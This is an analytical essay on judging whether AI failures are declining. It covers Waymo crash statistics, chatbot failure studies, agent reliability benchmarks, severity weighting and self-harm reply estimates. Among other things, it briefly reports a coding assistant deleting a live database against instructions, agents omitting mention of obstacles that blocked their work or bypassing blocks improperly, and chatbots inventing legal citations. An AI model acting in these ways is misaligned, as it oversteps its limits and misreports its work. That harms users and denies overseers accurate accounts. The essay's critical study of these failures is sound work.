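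Small numbers also affect the results by crash type. Waymo's cars drove into the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, a significant difference even though it rests on two crashes. Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 40% less often, with an interval from 65% less to 3% more. The rate for cyclist crashes was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it rests on three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 3.7 times as high. Waymo's later injury data include 9 cyclist crashes where human drivers would have had 65. Although the two datasets define a crash differently, an analyst who had inferred a persistent weakness with cyclists from the three earlier crashes would probably have been wrong.

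Teoh and colleagues also list Waymo's crash rate by year, which is the closest either study comes to showing a trend. The rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024. With 16 crashes in the first year and 47 in the second, the data are compatible with anything from a 62% fall to a 19% rise. They don't split the yearly rates by crash type, and 64 crashes would be too few to do so. The human crash rate in San Francisco also fell by a quarter between those two years. Even a yearly comparison with human drivers would therefore reflect changes in both rates, and Waymo's advantage could shrink in a year when its own cars improved.

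Crashes in which other drivers rear-end driverless cars are the best candidate for a failure that has been slow to fix. They made up most of the crashes that companies testing in California reported between 2014 and early 2017, according to a study by Favarò and colleagues cited in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to NHTSA, later examined more than 200 crashes of Cruise, Waymo and Zoox cars from the end of 2021 to late 2023. Nearly half were of this kind, according to Land Line's *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025). Cummings puts much of the blame on phantom braking, in which a car stops hard for an object that isn't there.

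A type of crash can make up a large share of the total for a decade without being a failure that is slow to fix. If a car almost never drives into anyone else, its remaining crashes will mostly be ones in which others drive into it, even if its braking is faultless. Jang looked at the more serious rear-end crashes of all driverless operators from 2021 to 2024. For every 100 in which someone hit the driverless car from behind, there were about 12 in which the driverless car hit someone else from behind. Among human drivers the two numbers are equal. Jang also found that 52% of the driverless cars in rear-end crashes were standing still at impact, compared with 65% of human-driven vehicles, and sees no sign there of an unusual driving style. That doesn't rule out phantom braking, because a car that brakes needlessly may be hit while it is still moving or after it has stopped.

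Jang mainly compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage data and so covers every operator. Under every definition Jang used, single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each made up a smaller share of crashes among driverless cars than among human drivers. Other differences in the mix turned out to be artefacts. When Jang counted any crash with a towed vehicle as serious, backing crashes looked ten times as common among driverless cars as among human drivers. But operators tow their own cars whenever the software can't resume driving, even if the cars are undamaged. When Jang counted only crashes in which the other vehicle was towed, no backing crashes remained.

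Waymo's published data may be enough to calculate the missing trend by crash type. The company lists its crashes with their dates and types and regularly updates its mileage. An analyst could use these to calculate a front-to-rear crash rate for each half-year. An earlier version of Waymo's page gave 170.7 million miles up to December 2025, so the fleet drove about 100 million more in the following six months, nearly twice the distance covered by Kusano and colleagues' entire study. The front-to-rear rate would still not cover robotaxis passing stopped school buses.

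### Chatbots

One study compares older and newer chatbots on the same exposure, and its main result does not fit the idea that one type of failure becomes dominant.

*Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) uses 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Users had received free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Potts and Sudhof left out explicit material and attempts to trick the chatbot, so the sample consists of fairly ordinary conversations with a deployed system, mainly GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

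Potts and Sudhof had language models classify 100,000 conversations in two steps. Three models first marked individual turns with signals, such as a user expressing frustration or a chatbot acknowledging a correction. Claude Opus 4.6 then used a summary of those signals to decide whether each conversation had failed and how. On a sample of 10,000, GPT-5.4 agreed with 94% of its decisions. When the two models worked from the conversations directly, they agreed on about 85%. This agreement is some reassurance, although two models can make the same mistakes.

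By this method, 63% of the conversations contained a failure. Users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of the failed conversations and gave one in 12%, while the other 9% were mixed. A company that waited for complaints would therefore notice about one failure in eight.

The most common type was the "walkaway", in which the user abruptly leaves. The next most common were the "silent mismatch", in which the chatbot pursues a different goal from the user's but its answer is plausible enough to pass, and the "confidence trap", in which it gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it. Each of these was more common than all failures with a clear complaint combined. The other types mostly require a longer exchange, such as one in which the chatbot contradicts itself or drifts from the task.

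The 79% figure depends partly on conversation length. In 63% of the sample, the user sent only one message and so had no later turn to complain in. Among longer conversations, the share of invisible failures was 50%, which is probably a better estimate of how often users keep quiet when they could complain.

Potts and Sudhof then had four newer models answer the prompts from 2,000 single-message conversations. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 from OpenAI, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic. The failure rate was 41.7% for the original answers and below 10% for the newer models. The mix of failure types was much the same.

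The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap seem to have declined by roughly similar proportions, so no common type came to make up a much larger share of failures. If a type had made up a tenth of the original failures and not declined at all, it would have affected 4.2% of conversations both before and after, and would have accounted for more than 40% of the newer models' failures. This comparison is weak evidence about rarer types, because each newer model produced fewer than 200 failures in all.

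One reason may be that these types describe what a failure looks like to the user. A silent mismatch can come from a misread instruction, a missing piece of context or a lazy guess, and developers may fix some of these causes quickly and others hardly at all. The signals from the first step are closer to individual habits of the chatbot, and they did not decline together:

| Signal in 2,000 conversations | Original answers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Change |
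|---|---|---|---|
| Drifts off topic | 74 | 0 | −100% |
| Stalls the conversation | 167 | 8 | −95% |
| Answers without asking for clarification | 790 | 434 | −45% |
| Makes a silent assumption | 316 | 199 | −37% |
| Ethical tension | 102 | 106 | +4% |
| Delivers more than the user wanted | 344 | 558 | +62% |
| Malfunctions | 30 | 69 | +130% |

Each row compares two rates on the same prompts, so exposure is equal. Silent assumptions fell by 37% while the overall failure rate fell by more than three quarters. They would meet the definition of a slow-to-fix category if they counted as failures, but they are signals that don't always lead to failure. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered without asking for clarification in 434 conversations and failed in fewer than 200, so it must often have guessed correctly or done no damage. Potts and Sudhof suggest that malfunctions may have increased because users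 now expect more of chatbots, but that can't explain an increase on identical prompts from 2023 and 2024.

The replay has other limits. The people who wrote the prompts never saw the new answers and could not object to them, so, unsurprisingly, nearly all the newer models' failures counted as invisible. Failures that develop over several turns had little or no chance to occur. Users today also ask for different and often harder things, and they use products with search and memory, whereas Potts and Sudhof queried the models without either. Rare but severe failures, such as a harmful reply to someone considering self-harm, would hardly appear among 2,000 everyday prompts.

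The grading may also make the newer models look more reliable than they are. The grader, Opus 4.6, is far more capable than the models of 2023, and Potts and Sudhof argue that this lets it detect those models' failures reliably. It has no such advantage over GPT-5.4 or over itself. If a model can't tell that its own confident answer is wrong, a grader of the same ability may not be able to either, so the confidence trap is the type of failure most likely to have been missed.

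Invented citations in court filings are a well-known result of this kind of misplaced confidence. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The legal researcher Damien Charlotin has since kept a public database of court decisions about such filings, and it had several hundred entries by the end of 2025. The problem has not gone away, and *AI's Reliability Gap*, a 2026 essay on why AI has had little economic effect, still lists top law firms among those that AI errors have embarrassed.

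This shows that the failure keeps happening, but not that its rate is declining slowly. Nobody knows how many briefs lawyers now write with a chatbot's help, but the number has surely grown a great deal since 2023. Each failure is probably also more likely to be recorded, because judges and opposing lawyers have learned to check citations. To measure how the rate has changed, someone would have to check the citations in a random sample of filings from each year, including filings nobody had objected to.

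### Agents

AI agents carry out tasks in several steps, for example by running code, searching files or placing orders. People widely believe that they remain unreliable. In an Anthropic survey of over 80,000 people, unreliability was the most frequent concern about AI. These impressions don't show whether agents are failing as often as before or people are giving them more difficult work.

Deployment data on agents are scarce and lack a time dimension. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Compound AI System Reliability*, analysed 150 incidents (97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies) in systems that combine a language model with other components, such as a document search or external tools. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing output that passed every automatic check but was wrong. People took 4.2 days on average to notice these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.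 At one company, a scheduled job switched the search component to a different model without updating the part that processed the questions. The search returned irrelevant documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them for nine days until a user complained.

Silent failures are plausibly slow to fix, since engineers can't repair what they haven't noticed, but Paul and Nandy give no yearly rates that could confirm this. They also included only incidents that had a documented cause and had either affected users or alerted an engineer. This leaves out silent failures that nobody found, so the true share of silent failures is probably above 51% and the true delay longer.

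The evidence on change over time comes from tests. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) evaluated 15 models, released over 24 months, on two sets of agent tasks. Accuracy rose substantially, while overall reliability improved only slightly, and the pattern was much the same across the major developers' models. Accuracy was the fraction of tasks an agent completed, and reliability, measured separately, was the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability. An agent scores high on consistency if it gets the same result in the same way at similar cost when it repeats a task, on robustness if it performs as well after a tool fails or someone rewords the instructions, and on predictability if its stated confidence matches its results.

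Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy. For consistency of outcome this is not quite true. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, its score on that task is

C = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds one time in ten scores 0.64 for outcome consistency. If it improves to five in ten, the score drops to zero, and it returns to 0.64 only when the agent succeeds nine times in ten. A model that starts to succeed at tasks it used to fail every time will therefore look less consistent for a while. This may explain some of the lag in reliability, but it can't explain all of it, because outcomes make up only a third of the consistency score, and robustness and predictability follow different formulas.

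Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the average because, they argue, a mean would hide rare disasters. They score it by how often an agent breaks rules, such as a ban on exposing personal data, and how serious the violations are. *AI's Reliability Gap* quotes their results for two models from earlier in 2026. GPT 5.5 committed violations of medium or high severity on 6% of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12%. Rabanser and colleagues also mention a failure in deployment, in which a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. A single case doesn't show how often such failures happen.

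OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) compares successive model versions, again using test results. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers and users intend, the two new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

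Here one category of failure rose while a related one fell, as we would expect to see in the first two data points for a slow-to-fix category. But the agent may also have had more chances to fail. An agent that no longer gets around blocks by improper means will end up blocked more often, so it will have more obstacles to mention. The useful measure is therefore omissions per obstacle. OpenAI also found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions, so this failure may be easy to fix.

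### Will the remaining errors be random?

A more general prediction about which errors will remain comes from Hägele and colleagues, who published *The Hot Mess of AI* in 2026. They distinguish errors that a model makes in the same way every time from errors that vary between attempts. In statistics, the first kind is called bias and the second variance:

expected error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define a model's *incoherence* as variance divided by total error. Across the tasks and models they tested, failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned or acted. The effect of model size was mixed, but in several experiments larger models were more incoherent. The researchers therefore expect that as AI systems take on harder tasks, their failures will look more like industrial accidents and less like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

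If they are right, the remaining failures will be hard to repair one at a time. An engineer who repeats a failed task may see it succeed and wrongly conclude that the last change solved the problem. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports results that suggest failures are much more random on some tests than on others. On TaxBench, a set of real tax problems, GPT 5.5 Pro solved 78% of the tasks on a single attempt but only 29% on all five attempts. If it had always failed the same tasks, both figures would be 78%. If it had an equal chance on every task each time, the second would be 0.78⁵, which is 29%. Its failures there seem to be almost entirely random, unless someone calculated the second figure from the first. On a test of banking support, GPT 5.5 solved about 37% of tasks on one attempt and 21% on all four. An equal chance on every task would have given 2%, so the outcome there depended heavily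 on the task.

One objection to the prediction is that incoherence is the share of error due to variance, so it can be high even when bias and variance are both small. Suppose a model passes a task with probability p and otherwise fails. The expected squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence is p. A model that improves from 50% to 90% becomes more incoherent by this measure, although its variance falls from 0.25 to 0.09. This arithmetic doesn't explain why failures grew more incoherent with longer reasoning, since models tend to do worse on long problems, which would lower incoherence here.

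Varied behaviour also doesn't prove that a model lacks a consistent aim. An agent that wrongly deletes a file in one run out of ten has high variance on that task, but it may delete the file for the same reason each time, whenever a particular condition arises. The omissions in OpenAI's tests also count against the prediction, because instructions reduce them, which suggests a stable tendency more than a series of accidents.

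Random failures can still be fixable. If each attempt has a better than even chance of being right, a company can run the agent several times and take the majority answer, which removes much of the variance without anyone finding a cause. This works for a tax calculation, but not for an action that can't be undone, such as deleting a live database, unless the agent has to settle on a plan before it acts.

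Hägele and colleagues' evidence comes from tests, and similar evidence would be hard to collect in deployment. Separating bias from variance requires many attempts at the same task under the same conditions, but an incident record usually contains only one failed attempt.

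## How can an overall figure improve while a serious failure persists?

Private employers in the United States reported 5.7% fewer injuries and illnesses in 2020 than in 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* (2026). Over the same period, respiratory illnesses among their workers rose from 10,800 to 428,700. The pandemic that made people ill also kept many away from work, and injuries fell by 577,000, more than offsetting the rise in illnesses, so that rise was not visible in the total.

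An AI system's incident count or failure rate can likewise improve while a serious failure persists. Minor failures may outnumber serious ones so heavily that the serious ones barely affect the total. People may start using the system for easier tasks, or use may grow faster than the failure rate falls. The risk may also be much higher for one group of users than for the rest.

### Minor failures outnumber grave ones

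An ordinary count treats every incident as equally bad. In the chatbot example, yearly incidents fell from 1,000 to 278 over five years of growing use, although those in category C rose from 10 to 160. Suppose A and B are nuisances such as wrong opening hours, C is dangerous medical advice, and one C incident does as much harm as 50 of the others. The weighted yearly totals are then

at launch: 900 + 90 + 50 × 10 = 1,490

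after five years: 28 + 90 + 50 × 160 = 8,118

The weighted total falls to 1,411 in the first year and rises after that, while the raw count keeps falling until the fourth year. The two figures therefore move in opposite directions for three years.

The number 50 is arbitrary, but the direction of the result doesn't depend much on it:

| Weight of one C incident | Weighted total at launch | Weighted total after five years | Change in weighted rate per use |
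|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 278 | −99% |
| 10 | 1,090 | 1,718 | −95% |
| 50 | 1,490 | 8,118 | −83% |
| 1,000 | 10,990 | 160,118 | −54% |

If dangerous medical advice is counted as more than about 5.8 times as bad as wrong opening hours, the total yearly harm is higher after five years than at launch. People who disagree about whether it is 20 or 200 times as bad can therefore still agree that the yearly harm has grown. They can also agree that the chatbot has become safer per use, since the rate of every category of failure has fallen, but they will disagree about how much safer.

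The choice of weights affects who looks good. A company that publishes its own safety figures benefits from a low weight for its worst category, while a lawyer suing the company benefits from a high one. A regulator has less at stake but still has to compare harms that have no common unit, such as a death and a wrongful arrest. An unweighted count also involves a choice, because it gives every incident a weight of one. Fixing the weights before looking at the data helps, as does publishing the weight at which the conclusion would change, which here is 5.8.

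The analyst also has to decide whether to weight incidents by the harm they caused or the harm they could have caused. A driverless taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone gets a weight near zero under the first method and a high weight under the second.

Heavy weights also make a total less stable. If incidents occur independently, chance alone would typically move the raw count at launch by about 32, or 3%, and the weighted total by about 160, or 11%. Nearly all of the weighted total's variation comes from the ten C incidents. An analyst can find out whether C is slow to fix without using weights, by tracking the rate of C incidents per use.

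### Injuries at work fell faster than deaths

Workplace statistics are the best long record of both minor and fatal harm. American employers must record any injury or illness that needs more than first aid, or that leads to days off, lighter duties or a transfer. The rate of recordable cases fell from 8.9 per 100 full-time workers in 1992 to 3.2 in 2014, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfatal occupational injuries and illnesses, 1976–2014* (2016). By 2025 it was 2.3, 74% lower than in 1992.

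Deaths fell much less. *25 Years Of Worker Injury, Illness, And Fatality Case Data* (Reeve, Stephens and colleagues, 2019) reports that fatal injuries dropped by 17% between 1992 and 2016. The workforce grew over those years, so the death rate must have fallen by more than 17%, but progress has since nearly stopped. The rate was 3.4 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers in 2015, 3.7 in 2022 and 3.3 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Fatal work injuries down in 2024*, 2026).

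The National Safety Council's *Work-related Fatality Trends* reports a death rate, excluding homicides and suicides, of 2.9 per 100,000 workers in both 2013 and 2024. Between those two years, the rate of recordable injuries and illnesses fell by 30%, from 3.3 to 2.3 per 100 workers.

The official injury total excludes deaths, but including them would barely change it. In 2024 there were about 490 recordable cases for every death. If deaths had doubled, a combined total would have risen by 0.2%.

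Part of the gap between the two trends may come from reporting, since an employer can leave a sprained wrist off the record more easily than a death. SHP's *Safety Metrics*, an article in a British trade magazine, names under-reporting and misjudged severity as the main biases in injury rates. If employers have become less willing to record minor injuries, the true injury rate fell by less than 74%.

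*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a company's injury rate indicates anything about its safety. TRIR, the total recordable incident rate, is the number of recordable cases per 200,000 hours worked, or roughly per 100 full-time workers per year. It counts a cut finger that needs four stitches the same as a death. Clients use TRIR to choose contractors, and companies use it to judge managers.

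Hallowell and colleagues studied 15 years of monthly data on injuries, deaths and hours worked, supplied by ten construction companies. The stated total of 3.26 trillion hours can't be right, because it would require about 109 million full-time workers, roughly the whole US private sector. The researchers fitted a statistical model to each company's record and checked how well it predicted later injury rates. They concluded that 96% to 98% of the variation was random, and that a company needs at least 100 months of data before its past rate has reasonable predictive power. They also found no association between the injury rate and deaths.

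Randomness mainly distorts rates based on few cases. A company with five injuries in a million hours has a rate of 1.0, but the 95% interval runs from 0.43 to 2.34. The national rate doesn't have this problem because it is based on over two million cases a year. A chatbot company with millions of conversations also has plenty of data on its common failures.

The lack of an association with deaths would matter even for a company with unlimited data, because it would mean that preventing cut fingers does little to prevent fatal falls. But deaths are rare at any one company, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest association. The SHP article also cites mining research by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which found strong evidence that injury measures *can* predict future deaths. Whether minor and serious failures share causes probably varies between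 industries, and would need checking for any AI system. Hallowell and a colleague have since proposed an injury measure based on severity, which CSRA includes in its *Alternatives to TRIR*.

### The mix of uses changes

A failure rate can fall overall while it rises for every single use of the system. Suppose people ask a chatbot two kinds of question, and that it fails ten times as often on medical questions as on everyday ones. In the second year, a phone maker builds the chatbot into its products, which brings in millions of everyday questions:

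| | Conversations, year 1 | Failures per 1,000, year 1 | Conversations, year 2 | Failures per 1,000, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 400,000 | 20 | 400,000 | 25 |
| Everyday questions | 600,000 | 2 | 3,600,000 | 3 |
| All questions | 1,000,000 | 9.2 | 4,000,000 | 5.2 |

The chatbot got worse at both kinds of question, yet its overall failure rate fell by 43%. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happened because the overall rate is an average weighted by the number of conversations of each kind, and the share of medical questions dropped from 40% to 10%.

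Epidemiologists face the same problem when they compare death rates in a young country and an old one, and their solution is to apply both sets of rates to one fixed population. If the second-year chatbot had received the first year's mix of questions, its failure rate would have been

0.4 × 25 + 0.6 × 3 = 11.8 per 1,000

which is 28% higher than in the first year. This method, called direct standardisation, only corrects for differences that someone has recorded. A company that logs the number of conversations but not their subject can't use it.

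Conversely, an improving agent's overall failure rate may rise if people trust it with harder tasks, even though it fails less often at every kind of task.

### Use grows faster than the failure rate falls

Mengesha and colleagues designed their framework to distinguish a system that has become more dangerous from one that more people use. It begins with a monitoring question in a fixed form, which they call SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event, timeframe): among subjects with a certain opportunity for harm, how many risk events occur per period? The taxi company, for example, might ask how many of the driverless taxis that meet a stopped school bus drive past it each year.

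The analyst then estimates the number of harmful events H and the exposure E in two periods. Direct measurement is best, then a combination of indirect sources, then the judgement of experts. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst abstains. The harm per exposure is H/E, and its change between the periods is

(H₂/H₁) / (E₂/E₁)

A value below one means that the system has become safer per exposure. Combined with the direction of exposure, it gives four trajectories:

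| | Exposure rises | Exposure falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rises** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falls** | Mitigating | Receding |

An escalating harm requires urgent action. A concentrating harm affects fewer people, but those still exposed need protection. A mitigating harm should be monitored in case the safeguards fail, while a receding harm may require nothing new. A harm can't be classified if either trend is too small or too uncertain.

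Mengesha and colleagues count 537 driverless-car crashes with injury or property damage in the United States in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. They estimate that mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Although the number of crashes nearly doubled, the lower rate makes the trajectory mitigating.

The 2025 mileage is a rough estimate, scaled up from Waymo's miles using the average of Waymo's share of all driverless miles (about 49%) and its share of crash reports (68%). Using 49% alone gives 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% alone gives 7.5, so the rate falls either way. But if both percentages are correct, Waymo reported about twice as many crashes per mile as all other operators combined, perhaps because it drives more in busy cities. The combined rate would then change whenever Waymo's share of the mileage did, even if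 no car drove differently.

Their main case study concerns chatbots and people at risk of self-harm. The monitoring question asks in how many conversations per year, among those in which a US user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm, the chatbot encourages these or fails to discourage them. They estimate 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Harmful replies occurred in 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the rate fell from 60% to 33%. The change in harm per exposure is

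(4/2.4) / (12/4) = 1.67/3 = 0.56

Mengesha and colleagues print this calculation with the fraction inverted, as 3/1.7 = 0.55. Three divided by 1.7 is about 1.8, which would mean that chatbots had become much more dangerous, but their result and conclusion are right.

This trajectory is also mitigating. The rate halves in about 14 months at that pace, but exposure doubled in less than eight months, so the number of harmful replies rose by two thirds. Readers need both figures, because they would conclude from the number alone that chatbots were getting worse and might miss 1.6 million additional harmful replies if they saw only the rate.

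### How far the self-harm estimate can be trusted

Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of these conversations rather than counting them. By their estimate, weekly US users of all chatbots grew from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users had a conversation about suicide or self-harm each week, and that 60% of the replies were harmful until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. The entire improvement therefore comes from two updates to ChatGPT's default model.

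Yearly totals don't show how abrupt this improvement is. These inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024. If user numbers changed at a steady rate between the known figures, the weekly number rose to almost 150,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 29,000 in December. About four fifths of the harmful replies in 2025 came before August. The yearly total rose by two thirds, even though the weekly number ended slightly below its January 2024 level. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect a rise and fall within a period.

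The 0.15% and the shares of harmful replies come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The 0.15% is OpenAI's October 2025 estimate for real users, which Mengesha and colleagues also apply to all of 2024. OpenAI measured the harmful shares on test conversations it chose because they were likely to produce bad replies, and it warns that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic". The share of harmful replies in ordinary use was probably far lower, so the estimates of 2.4 and 4 million are probably far too high.

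The trend could still be right if replies in real conversations improved by the same proportion as in the tests. OpenAI's results differ on how large the improvement was. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, bad replies fell by 61% in the test of difficult self-harm conversations, from 23% to 9%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the same two versions and reports a fall of 47% in a test on intent to self-harm and 44% in a test on instructions for it. OpenAI estimates that bad replies fell by 65% in real conversations.

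The disagreement is larger for GPT-4o, the default model before August 2025. The shares that Mengesha and colleagues use imply that the October version of GPT-5 gave 87% fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, but clinicians who compared the two models' replies for OpenAI found only 52% fewer. The clinicians' judgement is also uncertain, since they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time in reviews of this kind.

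The most questionable step is to apply OpenAI's figures to every other company. According to Mengesha and colleagues, ChatGPT's share of users fell to around 60% by the end of 2025, so an error here affects a growing part of the estimate. The table shows what happens if the other companies' chatbots didn't improve at all, if the clinicians' 52% is right and the improvement came only in October, or both:

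| Assumption | Harmful replies in 2025 | Rate in 2025 | Harmful replies per week, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 4 million | 33% | 29,000 |
| Other companies stay at 60% | 5.3 million | 43% | 99,000 |
| All companies improve by 52%, in October | 6.0 million | 49% | 105,000 |
| ChatGPT improves by 52%, in October; others stay at 60% | 6.5 million | 53% | 147,000 |

The rate falls from 60% in every row, so the trajectory is mitigating under all of these assumptions, but the size of the fall depends on which ones are used. The weekly number of harmful replies at the end of 2025 might be back at its January 2024 level or nearly five times as high.

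Later evidence suggests that other companies did improve, though not at the same time or to the same level. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.1 responded inappropriately in 44% of longer test scenarios about suicide and self-harm, compared with 14% for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released in November 2025, three months after the first of the ChatGPT updates. The results also depend on the choice of test, as the same two models failed only 2.8% and 1.4% of the time on single messages that showed a clear risk.

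Transluce, an independent AI research lab, published a much broader comparison in August 2026. It covers 77 variants of models released between May 2024 and July 2026 by eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. In more than 50,000 simulated conversations with users in crisis, the newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, which supports the assumption that the trend extended beyond OpenAI. But the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, so one company's rate is a poor substitute for another's.

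Mengesha and colleagues express the uncertainty as weights of 59% for mitigating, 32% for unclassifiable and 10% for escalating, which they got by letting harm and exposure vary independently. But they had calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of bad replies, so an error in the number of users changes harm and exposure by the same factor and leaves the rate unchanged. The rate depends on the share of bad replies, about which the least is known.

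Three of the five case studies had too little data to classify the trend: cyberattacks on large financial companies, wrongful arrests after facial recognition, and investment scams with deepfakes. The study of wrongful arrests found six recorded cases in 2022 and between 15 and 71 in 2024, but no adequate figures on how often local police run facial recognition searches, so wrongful arrests could have become more or less common per search.

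### One group faces a higher risk

Suppose that teenagers account for a tenth of the at-risk conversations and that chatbots respond to them as badly as ever, with 60% harmful replies. If the rate for everyone else halves to 30%, the average is

0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33%

Mengesha and colleagues estimate exactly this rate for 2025, so their figures are compatible both with equal progress for all users and with no progress for teenagers.

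The second possibility is of some concern. Mengesha and colleagues note that most of the prominent suicide cases in which chatbots allegedly played a role involve teenagers. Many teenagers use apps with invented characters that tend to agree with users and validate them. Character.AI, the largest of these apps, grew from 28 million monthly users in 2024 to 45 million in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues suggest analysing teenagers or these apps separately, but no company had published the figures needed to do this.

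Workplace injury data are detailed enough to show one group getting worse while the overall rate stays the same. The injury and illness rate for all private employers was 2.3 per 100 workers in both 2024 and 2025. Of the 19 sectors that the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists, nine had a lower rate in 2025 and four had a higher one, after rounding. The rate in real estate and rental rose from 1.6 to 2.0. That sector has fewer than 2% of all cases, so even a 25% increase barely changes the national figure.

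A sector's total can also hide a rise within one group of workers. Transport and warehousing had about 261,000 cases in both years, but cases rose by 11% among couriers and messengers and fell in warehouses. Without data on the hours couriers worked, we can't tell whether their job became more dangerous or more people did it.

An average can hide failures in certain kinds of conversation, just as it can hide failures that affect certain groups of people. Transluce found that many of the remaining worrying replies occur when a user presents the situation as a practical task. For example, recent models would sometimes help write a farewell note to relatives, or a story with signs that it was about the user's own suicide. A single safety score across all 14 behaviours in the evaluation would mostly reflect the large improvement in replies to people in obvious crisis.

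An analyst can't keep splitting the data into smaller groups, because the counts soon become too small to interpret. It makes sense to start with groups where there is already reason to expect a higher risk, such as teenagers.

### When the total is the better guide

Conversely, a problem's growing share of cases doesn't necessarily mean that it is getting worse. Injuries serious enough to affect someone's work include those that cost the worker at least one day off and those that lead only to lighter duties or a transfer. Between 1992 and 2014, the second group's share of these injuries rose from 21% to 42%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, while its rate fell from 0.9 to 0.7 per 100 workers. The share grew because the rate of injuries with days off fell much faster, from 3.0 to 1.0. Employers may also have started to give injured workers lighter duties instead of sending them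 home, which would move cases from one group to the other without reducing the number of injuries.

If a company reclassifies dangerous medical advice as a formatting error, the recorded rate of dangerous advice falls, but the unweighted total number of incidents stays the same. The total is therefore a useful check on the categories.

The total is also a reasonable guide to priorities while the stubborn category, C, is small. At launch, halving category A prevents 450 incidents per million uses, while eliminating C prevents only 10. Eliminating C would do more good only if a C incident were more than 45 times as bad, and C by definition responds less to the current kind of repair, so an engineering team is probably right to start with A. After five years, with 32 million uses a year, eliminating A prevents 28 incidents annually and halving C prevents 80, so C becomes the priority even if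 every incident counts equally.

A favourable trend may also be a poor guide to how much harm remains. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a receding harm can still be a heavy burden, and that a concentrating harm at a high level may be more urgent than an escalating one at a low level. They add that a full analysis should subtract the harm an AI system prevents by replacing something worse.

Driverless cars can prevent enough crashes, compared with human drivers, to outweigh one type of crash that stops declining. Waymo's advantage over human drivers was smallest in front-to-rear injury crashes. If a regulator took the cars off the road because those crashes had stopped declining, and people drove the same miles instead, there would be about twice as many front-to-rear injury crashes and more than five times as many injury crashes overall.

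## Which failures get reported, and can the gaps be corrected?

Few AI failures are as well documented as injury crashes of driverless taxis. The car's sensors record the crash, the law requires a report, and the regulator publishes it. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that two medicines are safe to take together, there may be no trace outside the company's servers. One type of failure can therefore have more recorded cases than another solely because it has a higher inclusion probability, the chance that an event enters the database.

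### Six filters

Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that an event must pass to enter a public database. The percentages below are invented. Each is the chance that an event passes a filter, given that it has passed the earlier ones.

| Filter | What has to happen | Driverless taxi injures a pedestrian | Chatbot's advice makes someone ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone can notice the harm | 99% | 50% |
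| Attribution | Someone recognises it as an AI failure | 95% | 30% |
| Recording | A record exists and survives | 98% | 50% |
| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | 95% | 10% |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | 80% | 30% |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | 98% | 90% |
| **All six** | | **69%** | **0.2%** |

If the database held ten cases of each kind, about 15 pedestrians would have been injured and 4,900 people made ill. Even modest losses add up over six filters. An event with an 80% chance of passing each filter has a 26% chance of entering the database. If the chance at each filter is 60%, the overall chance falls to 5%.

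According to Mengesha and colleagues, the events most likely to enter incident data are sudden, dramatic and new, clearly involve AI, and harm English speakers who can make themselves heard. Bias cases that go to court have a moderate chance of being included, while slow, diffuse harm has a low chance. Their example is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No victim can afford to sue, no journalist writes about it, and the lender replaces the model before anyone has identified the pattern. The advantage of new events is a particular problem for tracking slow-to-fix failures, which continue long after they have stopped being news.

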